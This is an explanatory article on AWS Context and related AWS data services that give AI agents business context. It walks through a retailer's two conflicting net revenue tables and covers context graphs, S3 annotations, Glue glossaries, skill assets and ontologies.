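# AWS data and context services for AI agents at re:Invent 2026

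## What AWS announced and why agents need business context

AWS Context is a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. It builds a map of how a company's data, terms and rules relate, which AI agents consult while they work. An agent is a program in which an AI model plans steps and calls tools or databases to finish a task. AWS made the service generally available in December 2026 at re:Invent, its annual conference in Las Vegas, where it also previewed four features that adapt its Aurora database to agents. AWS Context is meant for agents that can reach a company's data but may misread it, while the Aurora features are meant for agents that need their own database to work in.

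### One question, two tables

Suppose a manager at a retailer asks an agent for last quarter's net revenue. The company's data warehouse, its central store for analysis, holds two tables with a column of that name. The sales team built one, which calculates net revenue as gross sales minus discounts. The finance team built the other, which also subtracts returned goods. With gross sales of $100 million, discounts of $8 million and returns of $5 million, the sales table gives $92 million and the finance table $87 million. The agent finds the sales table, writes a valid query and reports $92 million. The manager is preparing figures for the board and needed the $87 million figure, but no error message appears because the query was valid.

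The agent lacked business context, which is the definitions, rules, relationships and working knowledge that anyone needs to interpret a company's data correctly. Here the missing context is one sentence, "board reports use the finance definition", and perhaps only a few accountants know it. A more capable model may notice both tables and ask which one the manager means, which helps, but it can't work out from the numbers which convention the company has adopted. TechTarget wrote in June 2026 that an agent without relevant context makes inferences from whatever information it has, and its output can be wrong as a result.

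How much this matters depends on who relies on the answer. Gregorio Blanco, head of data for AI at the bank BBVA and an early user of AWS Context, said that in banking "a confident wrong number is worse than no number at all" (Lagonsin, 2026, *AWS launches context graph to help AI agents on data*).

Most large companies already own tools that hold part of the missing context. A data catalog, such as AWS Glue Data Catalog, lists an organization's tables and files with a description of each. It would list both revenue tables, but the agent couldn't tell which to use unless someone had described each one well. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt before it answers. This works well if the search finds a current policy document that defines net revenue, but it may return an old page from the sales team's wiki instead, and even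 the right passage may not name the table it applies to.

A knowledge graph can store that connection. Its nodes represent things and its edges represent the relations between them, so a node for the term "net revenue" can have one edge to the finance table and another to the rule about returns. AWS Context builds a context graph, which is a knowledge graph whose nodes are datasets, columns, documents, terms and rules. AWS Context is an example of a context layer, software that sits between stored data and agents and supplies business context when an agent requests it.

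Agents reach a context layer through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for calling outside tools and data sources, or through an ordinary programming interface. HKU SPACE's *Unlocking the power of Model Context Protocol (MCP) on AWS* lists what an MCP server can offer: functions that a model can call, data to include in its context, and prompt templates. One such function could look up the approved meaning of "net revenue". The service also uses Apache Iceberg, an open standard for tables that many query engines can read. According to AWS's *Context intelligence for your data and AI agents at scale*, a June 2026 post by AWS vice president Mai-Lan Tomsen Bukovec, the service writes its key metadata to Iceberg tables in Amazon S3, AWS's file storage service, where customers can query, audit or move it elsewhere.

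A person can also type a business rule directly into an agent's prompt. Lagonsin reports that businesses still rely on handwritten prompts, files and instructions specific to each agent, and that AWS considers these incomplete, hard to maintain and hard to scale. For a retailer with one agent and a dozen tables, a page of instructions would have settled the revenue question with little effort and without a shared service. A shared service becomes more useful as the number of agents and tables grows. If finance changes its treatment of returns, someone has to find and edit every prompt that repeats the old rule, and any agent whose prompt they miss will keep giving a figure based on that rule.

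Futurum Group, an analyst firm, says developers who want agents to draw on several kinds of data store have had to connect vector stores (databases that search by similarity of meaning), relational databases and caches themselves, through synchronization pipelines that break easily. In a real case similar to the revenue example, several teams at the manufacturer 3M queried the same sales order data during its trial of AWS Context. 3M's chief information officer, Bobby George, told Lagonsin that supply chain, finance and global business services now work from one governed definition of that data. Departments still have to agree on such a definition themselves, whichever software stores it.

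### From June to December

AWS had already run an internal version of the technology for more than a year, Lagonsin reports. By AWS's count, that internal graph covers more than 9 million nodes and over a million dashboards and datasets across Amazon's systems. A related graph in Amazon Quick, AWS's workplace assistant, catalogs datasets and dashboards for hundreds of thousands of daily users. Quick's graph was personal, built around what each user works with, and AWS presented AWS Context as its extension to the whole organization.

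AWS introduced Context on 17 June 2026 at the AWS Summit in New York, listing it as "coming soon." Swami Sivasubramanian, the AWS vice president responsible for agentic AI, gave the keynote (AWS, 2026). AWS also opened a preview of new features for Glue Data Catalog and released S3 annotations, which attach descriptive information to stored files, for general use.

In cloud computing, "preview" usually means that customers can try a feature before the vendor commits to it for production use. The June post applies the label to the Glue features but not to Context. Some customers had early access to Context before its general release, since 3M describes its own trial as a preview, but in June most companies could only read about the service. Jake Dolezal of McKnight Consulting Group, whom TechTarget interviewed at the time, described its value to AWS users as something that would come once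 it was generally available.

The service became generally available during re:Invent, which opened on 30 November according to the Japanese trade outlet クラウド Watch's *AWS、エージェント型AIを支えるデータ基盤を拡充* (2026). AWS had announced it almost six months earlier, but some coverage from that week presents it as a new launch. *Business context is a “fundamental” requirement for effective AI agents* (Kelly, 2026), for example, calls it new, as it was to customers, who could now switch it on.

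The exact day of the release is less certain, but 1 December is the likeliest. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *AWS Finally Brings the AI Fight*, treats Context as one of the subjects of that day's keynote. Lagonsin reported general availability on the afternoon of 3 December in New Zealand, which was still the evening of 2 December in Las Vegas, so the release had happened by then. Amazon's own news page for the conference lists the service without a date. In the Chinese market, the service is called "Amazon Context," the name used in PR Newswire's Chinese-language press release announcing general availability, *Amazon Context正式可用，并支持免费创建上下文图谱* (2026).

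In June, AWS said it had designed the service to connect to other vendors' data catalogs, but the connections to Snowflake and Databricks only entered preview in December. Companies that keep all their data in AWS's supported databases can therefore evaluate a finished product, while those with some tables in Snowflake would still depend on a preview feature for that data.

### The case AWS made on stage

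Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, devoted his keynote on 1 December to agents as a new class of user. *Agents at the center* (Albertson, 2026) quotes him as saying, "The agent is an important new customer," and adding that agents "are becoming the super users of data." Companies are still the paying customers, so the first remark is best read as a statement about design. Cloud services developed around people who read documentation, look at dashboards and ask a colleague when a column name puzzles them. A new analyst at the retailer would have asked somebody in finance which revenue table to use. An agent can get that answer only if someone has put it where software can find it.

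The "super users" remark is about how many queries agents run and what kind. When AWS set out its plans for DuckDB, an open-source database engine, in August 2026, it observed that agents "poke" and experiment their way through data much as people do. An agent exploring unfamiliar tables may run many small queries before it finds the one that answers the question, and each query takes time and costs money.

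Garman also argued that companies will give agents only small tasks unless they can trust them to behave as expected. Neha Rungta, director of applied science in AWS Identity, the group that handles access rights, had described the company's approach the night before: "An agent should pick its plan, but definitely not its permissions."

In his keynote on 2 December, Sivasubramanian told companies struggling to get useful results from AI in production that they were not alone. He blamed data infrastructure, which he called the "unsung hero" of AI. Albertson (2026) reports in *AWS builds out AI strategy with data management, context and on-prem Anthropic* that Sivasubramanian argued that agents depend on data and demand more of the systems that hold it, and that relational databases, which keep records in linked tables, cannot keep pace. "Your database is the new bottleneck," he said. He offered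 the Aurora features that AWS announced that day as the remedy.

Sivasubramanian had a commercial interest in this argument, but it is plausible for some kinds of work. An agent that changes software may need a realistic copy of the production database to test each change, and if a team takes a day to prepare that copy, the agent has to wait. Database branching, one of the Aurora features, is meant to reduce this delay. The argument has little force for the retailer's question, because a faster database would have returned the same $92 million sooner. Slow databases and missing business context are separate problems, and a company with limited money should find out which one is holding back its agents before it buys a product to fix either.

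Hinchcliffe reads the week's announcements as a bid by AWS to govern the work that agents do as well as supply the computing power. Several products that are not data services fit that reading. Amazon Ergo is an open-weights model for software engineering and running agents, which means customers can download its trained parameters. AWS Greenlight enforces rules on agents' actions and, according to Amazon's *2026 AWS re:Invent News Brief* (2026), uses automated reasoning to prove mathematically that agents follow them. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) announces that customers can run Anthropic's Claude models in their own data centers, on equipment that AWS installs and operates.

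None of these would have corrected the revenue figure. Reading the sales table doesn't break any rule Greenlight would normally enforce, and running a model in the customer's own building instead of the cloud gives it no more information about the finance team's conventions.

### What customers can use now

The table sorts the data announcements by how far along they were in the first week of December 2026. The entries for AWS Context and its additions are based on Lagonsin, those for S3 annotations and Glue on AWS, and those for DuckDB on Amazon.

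| Available now | In preview | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| AWS Context | Ontologies; Snowflake and Databricks catalogs; extended metadata and lineage discovery | Context for code, early 2027 |
| S3 annotations (since June 2026) | Glue business context, semantic search and skill assets (status in June 2026) | – |
| – | Four Aurora features, among them database branching, data groups and an integration with S3 Tables | – |
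| DuckDB in Amazon Athena (release stage unstated) | – | DuckDB in Amazon EMR and Amazon Redshift |

An ontology is an agreed, formal statement of what things exist in a business, what they are called and how they relate. The preview lets an organization bring its own ontology into AWS Context, so a retailer that had already defined net revenue could load that definition instead of waiting for software to infer one. Lineage is the record of which sources and processing steps produced a piece of data. It would show, for example, that the finance table draws on the returns system and the sales table does not, a likely reason their totals differ. AWS intends context for code to help software development agents reason over code repositories and understand how an application works.

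S3 annotations and the Glue features overlap with AWS Context enough to cause confusion. The cloud consultancy Caylent separates them by layer. Annotations belong to storage and describe individual files. Glue business context belongs to the catalog, where it adds descriptions and glossary terms to tables and columns, while skill assets point agents to runbooks and usage rules that a team keeps elsewhere. AWS Context sits above both layers and combines information from them into one graph for the whole organization. At the retailer, an annotation might mark a spreadsheet of returns as final, a glossary term in Glue might tie "net revenue" to a column in the finance table, and the graph would connect the two.

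The Glue entry is dated June because AWS opened that preview at the New York Summit. Lagonsin's December list of changes doesn't show the features moving to general availability. They may have left preview in between without much notice, so teams that plan to depend on them should check their status in AWS's documentation first.

DuckDB runs queries in SQL, the standard database language, directly against data files. AWS recommends it for everyday queries on up to a terabyte of data. In August AWS talked about combining DuckDB with its own analytics services "over time." In December Amazon said the work was starting with Athena, which queries files in S3, and would later extend to EMR, which runs large processing jobs, and Redshift, its data warehouse. It did not say whether the Athena version was a preview or a full release.

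The Aurora features are all previews. Database branching gives an agent an isolated copy of production data, and data groups control how a database organizes the records of different tenants (the customers who share it). The S3 Tables integration links Aurora's PostgreSQL version to Iceberg tables. In December 2026, a company could therefore use the context graph and file annotations in production, but would have to wait for the Aurora features.

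## Building a graph of company data from existing sources

AWS Context builds its graph from the tables, files and catalogs that a company already has. Lagonsin reports that the service connects to data and documents in place, so a retailer with ten years of sales records doesn't have to copy them into a new system first. The service collects metadata, such as table names, column types and the links between tables. This creates a second copy of the retailer's metadata, which has to be updated whenever someone renames a column or retires a table.

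### From a connected source to an approved relationship

AWS outlined the procedure in June, mostly from the point of view of the people who operate it. It has five steps:

1. An administrator connects data sources in the AWS Management Console, the website from which customers control AWS services.
2. The service reads the schema of each source (its tables, columns and data types) along with any descriptions that people have added.
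3. The service infers entities, which are the things that the data describes, such as customers and orders. It also infers how they relate and the join paths between them, meaning the chains of matching columns by which an agent can combine records from different tables.
4. A data steward, the person responsible for the meaning and quality of that data, reviews the inferred relationships in the console.
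5. The steward promotes the correct ones to production and can attach business definitions and usage rules.

According to AWS, customers can start with "just a few clicks" and without setting up servers. AWS describes the steward's role clearly enough for a customer to plan the work, but is much less specific about how the service reads sources and draws inferences. *AWS enters the context layer race with a graph that learns* (2026) quotes Swami Sivasubramanian's keynote claim that the service "automatically builds a knowledge graph from all your existing data." AWS also uses the word "automatically" in its June post, without explaining the method.

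If the service examines only column names and types, it will miss columns that match in content but not in name. If it also samples the values, it will find more of those matches, but it will be reading customer records. A bank's privacy team would want to know whether it does this before anyone connects a source.

The simplest way for software to find a join path is to read one that a person has declared. In a relational database, a primary key is a column that identifies each row, and a foreign key is a column whose values refer to another table's primary key. AWS's *Announcing the Agentic Catalog Experience in Amazon Quick* lists primary and foreign keys among the metadata that companies already have but that doesn't reach their analysis tools. Staff then re-enter it by hand, and their version becomes outdated when the original changes.

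A foreign key normally can't point from one database product into another, though, and agents often need those links. Software has to guess them from column names, overlapping values, or past queries that joined the two tables. AWS has published a tutorial for customers who want to build a similar graph themselves. It combines a property graph, whose nodes and edges can carry extra details, with an index for search by meaning and a layer that learns facts automatically. The tutorial works from the bottom up, starting with existing data. AWS Context may work similarly, but AWS doesn't present the tutorial as a description of the service.

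However the service makes its guesses, it has to discard nearly all the possible matches before a steward sees them. A company with 1,000 tables of 20 columns each has 20,000 columns and almost 200 million possible pairs. If the software proposed only one pair in 10,000, the steward would have about 20,000 proposals to review, which at one minute each would take more than eight weeks of full-time work. The real number may be far lower, but AWS's June post does not estimate how many proposals to expect or what share are usually right. It also does not specify whether agents can use a relationship before a steward approves it.

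In *AWS and the End of the Naive Agent*, an analysis for Futurum Group, Shimmin (2026) describes human curation as mandatory in a companion tool, the Context Ontology Accelerator. The tool shows experts where definitions conflict so they can resolve the conflicts before promoting a relationship.

### A customer, its orders and a contract

Shimmin illustrates the service with a customer record in Aurora, a transaction log in DynamoDB and a contract PDF in S3. Suppose the retailer from the revenue example also sells to hotels and cafés. Its `customers` table in Aurora has 40,000 rows, its `orders` table in DynamoDB has 900,000 orders from this year, and its signed contracts are PDF files in S3. A sales manager asks an agent whether Harbor Hotels has ordered enough this year to earn its contract discount, which starts at $200,000 in orders.

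The agent needs all three sources. Harbor Hotels has the `id` 1042 in the `customers` table. Each order has its own `id`, a `total`, and a `buyer` field that contains the customer's `id`. The discount and the threshold are in the contract.

The schema of the `orders` table contains little of this information because a DynamoDB schema defines only the table's key. The other fields can differ between items, so the service would have to read some orders or find a description of the table in Glue Data Catalog to learn that `buyer` exists.

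The graph has a node for each table, each column and the PDF. The edges from a table to its columns come directly from the metadata. The service has to infer the edges that cross from one source to another, and it might propose these three:

| From | Relation | To | Evidence | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `orders.buyer` | refers to | `customers.id` | Every buyer number is also a customer number | Yes |
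| Contract PDF | names a company in | `customers.name` | "Harbor Hotels" appears in the text | Yes |
| `customers.id` | matches | `orders.id` | The names are the same, and every customer number is also an order number | No |

The wrong match is plausible because both systems number their records from 1 upward. Customer numbers run to 40,000 and order numbers to 900,000, so every customer number is also an order number. A check of names, types or overlapping values could therefore favor the match. In the customer table, however, 1042 is Harbor Hotels, while in the order table it is a bakery's $300 order. An agent that followed this edge would report that Harbor Hotels had spent $300 and had not earned its discount, even if the company's real orders came to $260,000. As with the revenue question, no error message would appear.

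A steward could catch the mistake by opening order 1042 and seeing that its `buyer` is customer 77, or by counting the rows each join matches. Joining the tables on their two `id` columns gives each customer exactly one order and leaves 860,000 orders without a customer, which can't be right for a business with repeat customers. Joining through `buyer` matches all 900,000 orders. The steward would reject the `id` path and promote the `buyer` path. Someone who knew neither system might approve the wrong one because the column names match, so it helps if the reviewer comes from a team that works with the data.

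The link to the contract needs a different check. The contract might name the hotel group's legal entity while the `customers` table uses its trading name, or two customers might have the same name. A tax number that appears in both the contract and the table would be better evidence than a matching name.

### Which sources the service can read

Lagonsin's list of supported AWS services includes DynamoDB, as well as Aurora and RDS, which run relational databases for applications. For analysis, it includes the Redshift data warehouse, the Athena query service and the Iceberg tables in S3 Tables. The range is wide but doesn't cover "all your existing data." A spreadsheet on an employee's laptop, for example, would first have to be copied to a supported source.

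When Shimmin wrote in August, the initial connections ran through Glue Data Catalog and Managed Knowledge Base, an AWS service that makes documents searchable for AI models. The service chooses how to parse each type of file and keeps embedded images and metadata. AWS lists S3, Microsoft SharePoint and OneDrive, Google Drive, the team wiki Confluence and web pages as sources for the knowledge base, so a company with its contracts in SharePoint should check that the SharePoint connector also works with AWS Context. It should also ask what the knowledge base stores. Search services of this kind usually keep an index of the text, so some of a contract's content may exist in a second place even though the original file hasn't moved.

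Shimmin argued that the service's success would depend on AWS quickly adding connections to other data platforms and to business applications sold as online services. The December previews connect AWS Context to the catalogs of Snowflake and Databricks, whose platforms many companies use for analysis, but Lagonsin's list of additions includes no business applications.

Another preview extends what the service can discover through Glue Data Catalog. It covers assets from AWS's storage, streaming, database, analytics and machine learning services. It also collects lineage from these places:

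- Unity Catalog, the catalog in Databricks
- Horizon, the catalog in Snowflake
- jobs that run on Spark, an open-source engine for processing large amounts of data, in Amazon EMR or AWS Glue
- model training in Amazon SageMaker AI, AWS's machine learning service

Lineage helps an agent judge whether a table is suitable for a question. Suppose a Spark job adds up each customer's orders every night and writes the totals to a table called `yearly_spend`. The agent could get the total for Harbor Hotels from a single row, without a join. But the job reads only the orders in DynamoDB, and the retailer keeps its European orders in Snowflake. The table's name and columns don't show that those orders are missing. The agent can see from the lineage that the total comes only from DynamoDB, so it can add the European orders or warn the manager that they are missing.

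If the orders feed fails, staff can also follow lineage in the other direction to find every table and report that depends on the feed. Training lineage extends this to models, so a team that finds an error in the orders data can identify the models trained on it and retrain them. Lineage doesn't show whether a job's calculations are correct. It can confirm that the Spark job read the orders table, but someone still has to check that the job didn't count canceled orders.

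### The graph inside Amazon Quick

Shimmin traces the design of AWS Context to two graphs in Amazon Quick: SemStore, which Quick infers automatically over structured assets, and the Personal Knowledge Graph, which maps people, projects and messages.

AWS has described the personal graph in more detail than AWS Context. *Knowledge graph*, a page of Quick's documentation, explains that the desktop application extracts entities from Slack messages, email, other connected services and any local folders the user selects. It sorts them into ten categories, including people, customers, projects, events and defined terms. If a user asks for the latest on "Project Meridian," Quick can follow the graph's edges to the people involved, recent meetings, documents and Slack channels. The graph is stored on the user's computer and backed up in their AWS account. A later version of the documentation adds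 datasets and dashboards to the categories, so the personal graph now extends to structured data.

For structured data, people supply some of the graph's content. In *Amazon Quick introduces Dataset Q&A for conversational analytics against enterprise data* (2026), AWS says data owners can add instructions, business definitions and field descriptions, which go into a knowledge graph with the metadata. Quick searches this graph before it runs any query. In *Introducing Dataset Q&A*, AWS gives the example of a user who asks about "volume," which could mean row count, revenue or units shipped, and says the model can resolve such words without a predefined dictionary. Still, a company whose data owners have written good descriptions will probably get a better graph than one with thousands of unexplained columns.

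Amazon's own use is the main evidence that the approach works at a large scale. Its graph of 9 million nodes handles millions of queries a day from internal users, according to Lagonsin. In August, Shimmin gave the size as 10 million nodes and noted that Futurum had not verified Amazon's numbers. The difference in size may be only rounding.

That is roughly nine nodes for each of the million dashboards and datasets in the graph. A graph with a node for each of Amazon's customers and orders would be far larger, so most of the nodes probably describe tables, columns and reports. Likewise, the retailer's graph would need one node for the `orders` table, however many orders it contained. The size and traffic of Amazon's graph don't measure its accuracy, and Amazon's figures don't include the share of inferred edges that its staff had to correct.

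### Context for code

Context for code, the addition for software development agents, is due in early 2027. Its graph would probably have nodes for repositories (where teams keep their code), files, functions and services, with edges where one function calls another or a program reads from a database. AWS has announced the purpose but has not described the contents in that detail.

The retailer could use such a map to fix the cause of its wrong match. A developer might ask an agent to rename `buyer` to `customer_id` so that nobody confuses the columns again. The agent would first have to find every program that reads the field, such as the checkout service, the nightly Spark job and an old refund script. A text search for "buyer" would also return comments and unrelated variables. If AWS connects the code graph to the data graph, edges from each program to the fields it uses would give the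 agent a much shorter list. If AWS keeps the two separate, the agent could work out what the refund script does but miss that it depends on the `orders` table.

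## Adding the definitions and rules that the data does not state

AWS Context can find both of the retailer's revenue tables, but someone at the company has to supply the rule that board reports use the finance figure. The company can record such rules in AWS as notes about a single file, in the description of a table, or in an ontology that can cover the whole organization.

### What inference leaves open

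The retailer's schemas would show two decimal columns named `net_revenue`. Software that also reads the values can infer more. AWS's tutorial on building an ontology gives the example of one column with the codes SHIP, CANC, COMP and PEND and another with the words Shipped, Cancelled, Completed and Pending. A model given samples of both can infer that the codes stand for the words. It might also detect that the retailer's two revenue figures always differ by the amount of the returns, and derive both formulas from that.

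The formulas still don't show which figure the board uses, and usage records could be misleading. If sales staff query their table 50 times a day and finance staff query theirs a few times a quarter, a system that favors popular tables will pick the sales table, even if the board uses the finance figure.

Automatic cleanup can also hide the problem. In the tutorial, a model proposes a business term for each column, such as "Sales Region Code" for `rgn_code`. The software then looks for an existing term with the same name. If it finds none, it searches for terms with a similar meaning and uses the model to check whether they are equivalent. This works well for `rgn_code`, `region_identifier` and `territory_id`, which all mean the same thing, and AWS reports that 30–50% of terms get reused this way. But the retailer uses the same name for two different things. If the model proposed "Net Revenue"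 for both columns, the name check could attach them to a single term, and an agent would see no sign that it had to choose between them.

### Notes on a single file

Suppose the retailer's warehouse saves each quarter's returns in S3 as `returns-q3.csv`. The file goes through several drafts, and its columns don't show whether finance has approved it. Finance could record the approval in an S3 annotation named `status`, with this text:

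```
{"state": "final", "approved_by": "finance", "excludes": "goods still in transit"}
```

AWS's *Amazon S3 adds annotations to provide AI agents and analytics tools* (2026) sets the limit at 1 GB of annotations per object, which is S3's term for a stored file. Customers can change or delete annotations at any time. S3 already had user-defined metadata, with room for only 2 KB according to InfoQ (2026), and object tags, which are short labels. AWS's *Annotating your objects* compares tags with annotations:

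| | Object tags | Annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Number per object version | 10 | 1,000 |
| Size of each | 128 characters for the key, 256 for the value | 512 bytes for the name, 1 MiB for the content |
| Format | Pairs of short strings | Any text, including JSON and XML |
| Can be set during upload | Yes | No, only afterwards |
| Work with access policies, deletion schedules and cost reports | Yes | No |

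Tags are therefore still better for anything S3 has to act on. The retailer could tag a file so that S3 deletes it after seven years. An annotation could explain why the company keeps the file that long, but it would not affect when S3 deletes it. AWS calls tags immutable in its launch post, but its user guide lists an operation for changing them, so annotations mainly improve on tags by holding more data and giving it structure.

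Each annotation belongs to one version of one file. If the warehouse uploads a corrected `returns-q3.csv`, the new version starts without the "final" mark, so an agent can treat it as a draft until finance approves it. Finance could still mark the new version as final by mistake if the warehouse replaces the file while finance is checking the old one. To prevent this, the program that writes the annotation can include the identifier of the file that finance checked. S3 then rejects the annotation if the file has changed.

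Copying preserves annotations less reliably. A simple copy keeps them, but AWS's command-line tool and programming libraries may copy files larger than about 8 MB in parts, which omits the annotations unless the user asks for them. If an analyst copied a 50 MB returns file this way, the copy would lack both the approval and the warning about goods in transit.

When someone permanently deletes a file version, S3 deletes its annotations too. S3 keeps no history of an annotation's earlier text, even in storage that keeps old versions of files. If finance changed "final" back to "draft," the record of the earlier approval would disappear. A company that has to show auditors when it approved a file should keep a separate log. S3 sends notifications when someone adds, changes or deletes an annotation, and the company can use these to trigger log entries.

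To search across many files, a customer can turn on an annotation table, which S3 maintains in Iceberg format. AWS's *S3 Metadata annotation table schema* lists the table's columns, which include the file's name, the annotation's text and when it last changed. An agent could use the table to find every returns file that finance has marked as final. According to InfoQ, agents can also search the annotations in natural language through an MCP server. If files already have annotations, S3 takes minutes to hours to add them to the table.

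### Terms and instructions for tables

Glue Data Catalog is a better place than an annotation to define a term that dozens of tables use. During the preview, customers can attach custom metadata fields, glossary terms and skill assets to a table's entry, according to AWS's *Adding business context*. Custom fields follow a template, so every table can list its owner and update schedule in the same way.

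A glossary term has a name, a short description and an optional longer one. AWS defines "Active User," for example, as a user with at least one login in the last 30 days. AWS's *Create and manage business glossaries* describes a "Revenue Metrics" glossary in which each term includes its calculation, data sources and advice on how to interpret it. The retailer could define "Net revenue (sales)" and "Net revenue (finance)" this way and attach each to the right column.

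A glossary solves the problem of the scattered prompts because finance can change a definition once and the catalog uses the new text immediately, including any mistakes. During the preview, AWS offers no access control for individual catalog entries, so the retailer can't let only the finance team edit finance's definitions. Each table can have at most 10 glossary terms, which could be too few for a wide table with many specialized columns.

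Agents can find tables through semantic search, which ranks results by how close their meaning is to that of the query. In an example from AWS, a search for "customer purchases" finds a table called "Customer Sales Transactions," although only one word matches. A search for "net revenue" would probably find both of the retailer's tables, but the ranking would not show which one the board uses. An agent can restrict the search to tables with the finance term attached, but it first needs a way to determine that the finance term is the right one.

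Amazon SageMaker Data Agent, an AWS assistant that writes data queries, uses these definitions to help identify the right table. Classmethod's *I Actually Tried Amazon SageMaker Data Agent* (2026) explains that the assistant looks for tables it can access, then searches the business context for matching terms. It combines the results to choose a table and writes the query. The assistant can also use definitions synchronized from the catalog products Collibra, Atlan and Alation, so a company that already has a glossary in one of them doesn't have to write it again.

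Some knowledge is too long or too procedural for a definition. The retailer's analysts might know that they must exclude test orders, that return code 7 means damage in transit, and that a certain join counts gift cards twice. A skill asset can hold this kind of advice. It is a catalog entry with a link to instructions stored elsewhere, such as a text file in S3, a document in a code repository or a wiki page. AWS's *Skill assets for AI agents* describes how an agent uses one:

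1. The agent retrieves the catalog entry for a table.
2. It finds the identifiers of any skills that the company has linked to the table.
3. It fetches those skills and loads the linked instructions into its working context.

The agent therefore reads the advice about returns only when it works with a table linked to that advice. This saves space in the prompt, and AWS recommends keeping the instructions short for the same reason. But the catalog holds only the link, so if someone moves the wiki page or the agent lacks permission to open it, the agent will find the skill but not the instructions. The company also has to control who can edit the page, since misleading text in it could affect every agent that loads the skill.

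### An ontology for the whole company

An ontology defines terms, as a glossary does, and also states how the things those terms refer to are related. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Build a semantic layer for agentic AI on AWS with Stardog* gives a retail example. Its ontology defines customers and big spenders and links orders to the customers who placed them. It also records which system is the authority for each fact and how the company calculates its reported figures. An agent can use these relations to infer that it needs the order data as well as the customer list to answer a question about big spenders.

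PR Newswire's press release describes the ontology preview in AWS Context as a way to bring in expert knowledge. A bank or manufacturer may have spent years building an ontology in OWL, a common web standard for ontologies. Before relying on the preview, it should check whether AWS accepts OWL and which definition takes priority when an imported one contradicts what the service inferred.

Companies without an ontology can draft one with the Context Ontology Accelerator, an open-source tool that AWS introduced in the summer of 2026. AWS's *Context Ontology Accelerator* (2026) lists three stages, Scan, Model and Serve, and describes the tool as adding business meaning to a company's data and documents. The tool uses AI to draft definitions and relations. According to Shimmin, experts resolve any conflicts and can also attach formal ontologies.

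At the retailer, scanning would cover the two revenue tables and perhaps finance's written accounting policy. The modeling stage would produce two draft definitions of net revenue, one of which subtracts returns. Someone from sales and someone from finance would then have to agree that both are valid and decide when each applies. Agents should receive the result only after that.

AWS's tutorial recommends a similar division of work. Its software drafts what AWS calls "the foundational 80%" from existing data, and experts then answer a model's questions about the rest and confirm the relations it proposes. The alternative is for experts to define the concepts in workshops before anyone looks at the tables. AWS says that workshops produce well-formed ontologies, but that they can take months or years and the result may not match the data. The 80% figure looks like a rule of thumb, since the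 tutorial gives no measurement to support it. The part left to experts also contains the hardest cases, including net revenue.

### Net revenue from definition to answer

Suppose sales and finance agree on two entries for specific versions of net revenue. Above them, the ontology has a general concept called "net revenue", which has no formula and only links to the two entries.

| | Sales net revenue | Finance net revenue |
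|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Gross sales − discounts | Gross sales − discounts − returns |
| Source | `sales.net_revenue` | `finance.net_revenue` |
| Use for | Commissions and sales targets | Board reports, budgets and published accounts |
| Owner | Sales operations | Financial controller |
| Result for last quarter | $100m − $8m = $92m | $100m − $8m − $5m = $87m |

The last row, which isn't part of the ontology, is a good test of whether the definitions are precise enough. "Minus returns" is not. Suppose $1 million of the $5 million of goods that customers returned last quarter came from sales in the quarter before, and customers returned another $2 million of last quarter's purchases after the quarter ended. If finance counts returns when the goods come back, it subtracts $5 million and gets $87 million. If it counts them against the quarter of the original sale, it subtracts $4 million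 plus $2 million and gets $86 million. The finance entry therefore needs another sentence: "Count a return in the quarter in which the goods arrive."

The two departments also agree on a rule for choosing between the entries: "Use the definition that matches the purpose of the question. If the purpose is unclear, ask." An agent that follows it would handle these questions differently:

- **"What was net revenue last quarter? It's for the board."** The purpose matches the finance entry. The agent queries the finance table and answers "$87 million, after discounts and returns." By naming the deductions, it gives the manager a chance to notice if it has chosen the wrong definition.
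- **"Did we reach our net revenue target for sales commissions?"** The agent uses the sales table and compares the target with $92 million.
- **"What was net revenue last quarter?"** The question gives no purpose. The agent follows the links from the general concept to both versions and asks whether the figure is for financial reporting or for sales targets.

In BBVA's early trial, the bank's agent "asks when something is undefined," Gregorio Blanco told Lagonsin. AWS's *Find Data Lake Assets*, a set of published instructions for agents that search a company's data, includes a similar step. The agent must confirm ambiguous input before it searches, for example by asking whether the user meant a certain table or a certain storage location. That helps with an unclear table name. For an unclear business term, the agent also needs to see that there are two definitions, which is the reason to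 keep both under one general concept.

Asking isn't always practical. An agent that prepares a report overnight has nobody to ask, and a manager who has to answer a question before every figure may stop using the agent. The agent could instead give both numbers with their labels, which adds only one line. The company could also set a default based on the user's department, but this would fail in the original example if the manager preparing the board figures worked in sales.

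The rule is only text, so a model may still misapply it. For agents that only prepare board reports, the retailer could avoid the choice by giving them access to the finance table but not the sales table.

### Where to keep each rule

The best place for a rule depends mostly on how much data it covers. The retailer might divide its rules like this:

| Rule | Place | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The third-quarter returns file is final | S3 annotation | It applies to one version of one file |
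| This column counts only users who logged in within 30 days | Glue glossary term | Everyone who uses the column needs the same short definition |
| Exclude test orders, and join returns to orders as in this sample query | Skill asset | It is long, and agents need it only with certain tables |
| Board reports use finance net revenue | Ontology | It connects two departments' tables with a business purpose |

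A company that avoids preview features has fewer options, but it can still use annotations and AWS Context itself, which are generally available. The retailer's steward could attach the net revenue rule to the graph now and move it to an ontology later. AWS says teams can add such context by hand or with AI assistance.

The retailer should keep the full text of each rule in only one place. If a glossary term and a skill both contain the formula for net revenue, someone will eventually update one and forget the other. The skill could instead refer to the glossary term by name.

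### Finding entries that are wrong or out of date

A definition can become wrong when the business changes, even if nobody edits it. AWS lets users sort Glue search results by when each entry last changed, and the S3 annotation table has a similar date, so a steward could review everything that nobody has edited for a year. Many old definitions will still be correct, however, and a recent edit may only have fixed a spelling mistake. The date on a skill's catalog entry may also not reflect changes to the linked instructions, which people can edit separately.

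Changes to the data are a better reason for a review. AWS advises customers to check their skills when they rename columns, retire tables or change metrics. The retailer could add this check to its process for changing tables, so that nobody renames `buyer` without updating the sample queries that use it.

Comparing figures can also reveal that a definition is out of date. By definition, the retailer's two revenue figures should differ by exactly the value of the returns. Last quarter both the difference and the returns were $5 million. If finance started subtracting delivery refunds as well, which come to $1 million, its figure would fall to $86 million and the difference would grow to $6 million, while the returns stayed at $5 million. An automatic check after each quarter would flag the mismatch even if nobody in finance remembered to update the ontology.

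### How much work this takes

AWS's tutorial gives the most detailed indication of the effort, though it gives no figure in hours. Its method typically finds 200 to 300 meaningful relations per 1,000 columns, which AWS says would take analysts weeks to document by hand. People still have to check the relations it finds. If each check took two minutes, one steward would need a little over eight hours to check 250 relations.

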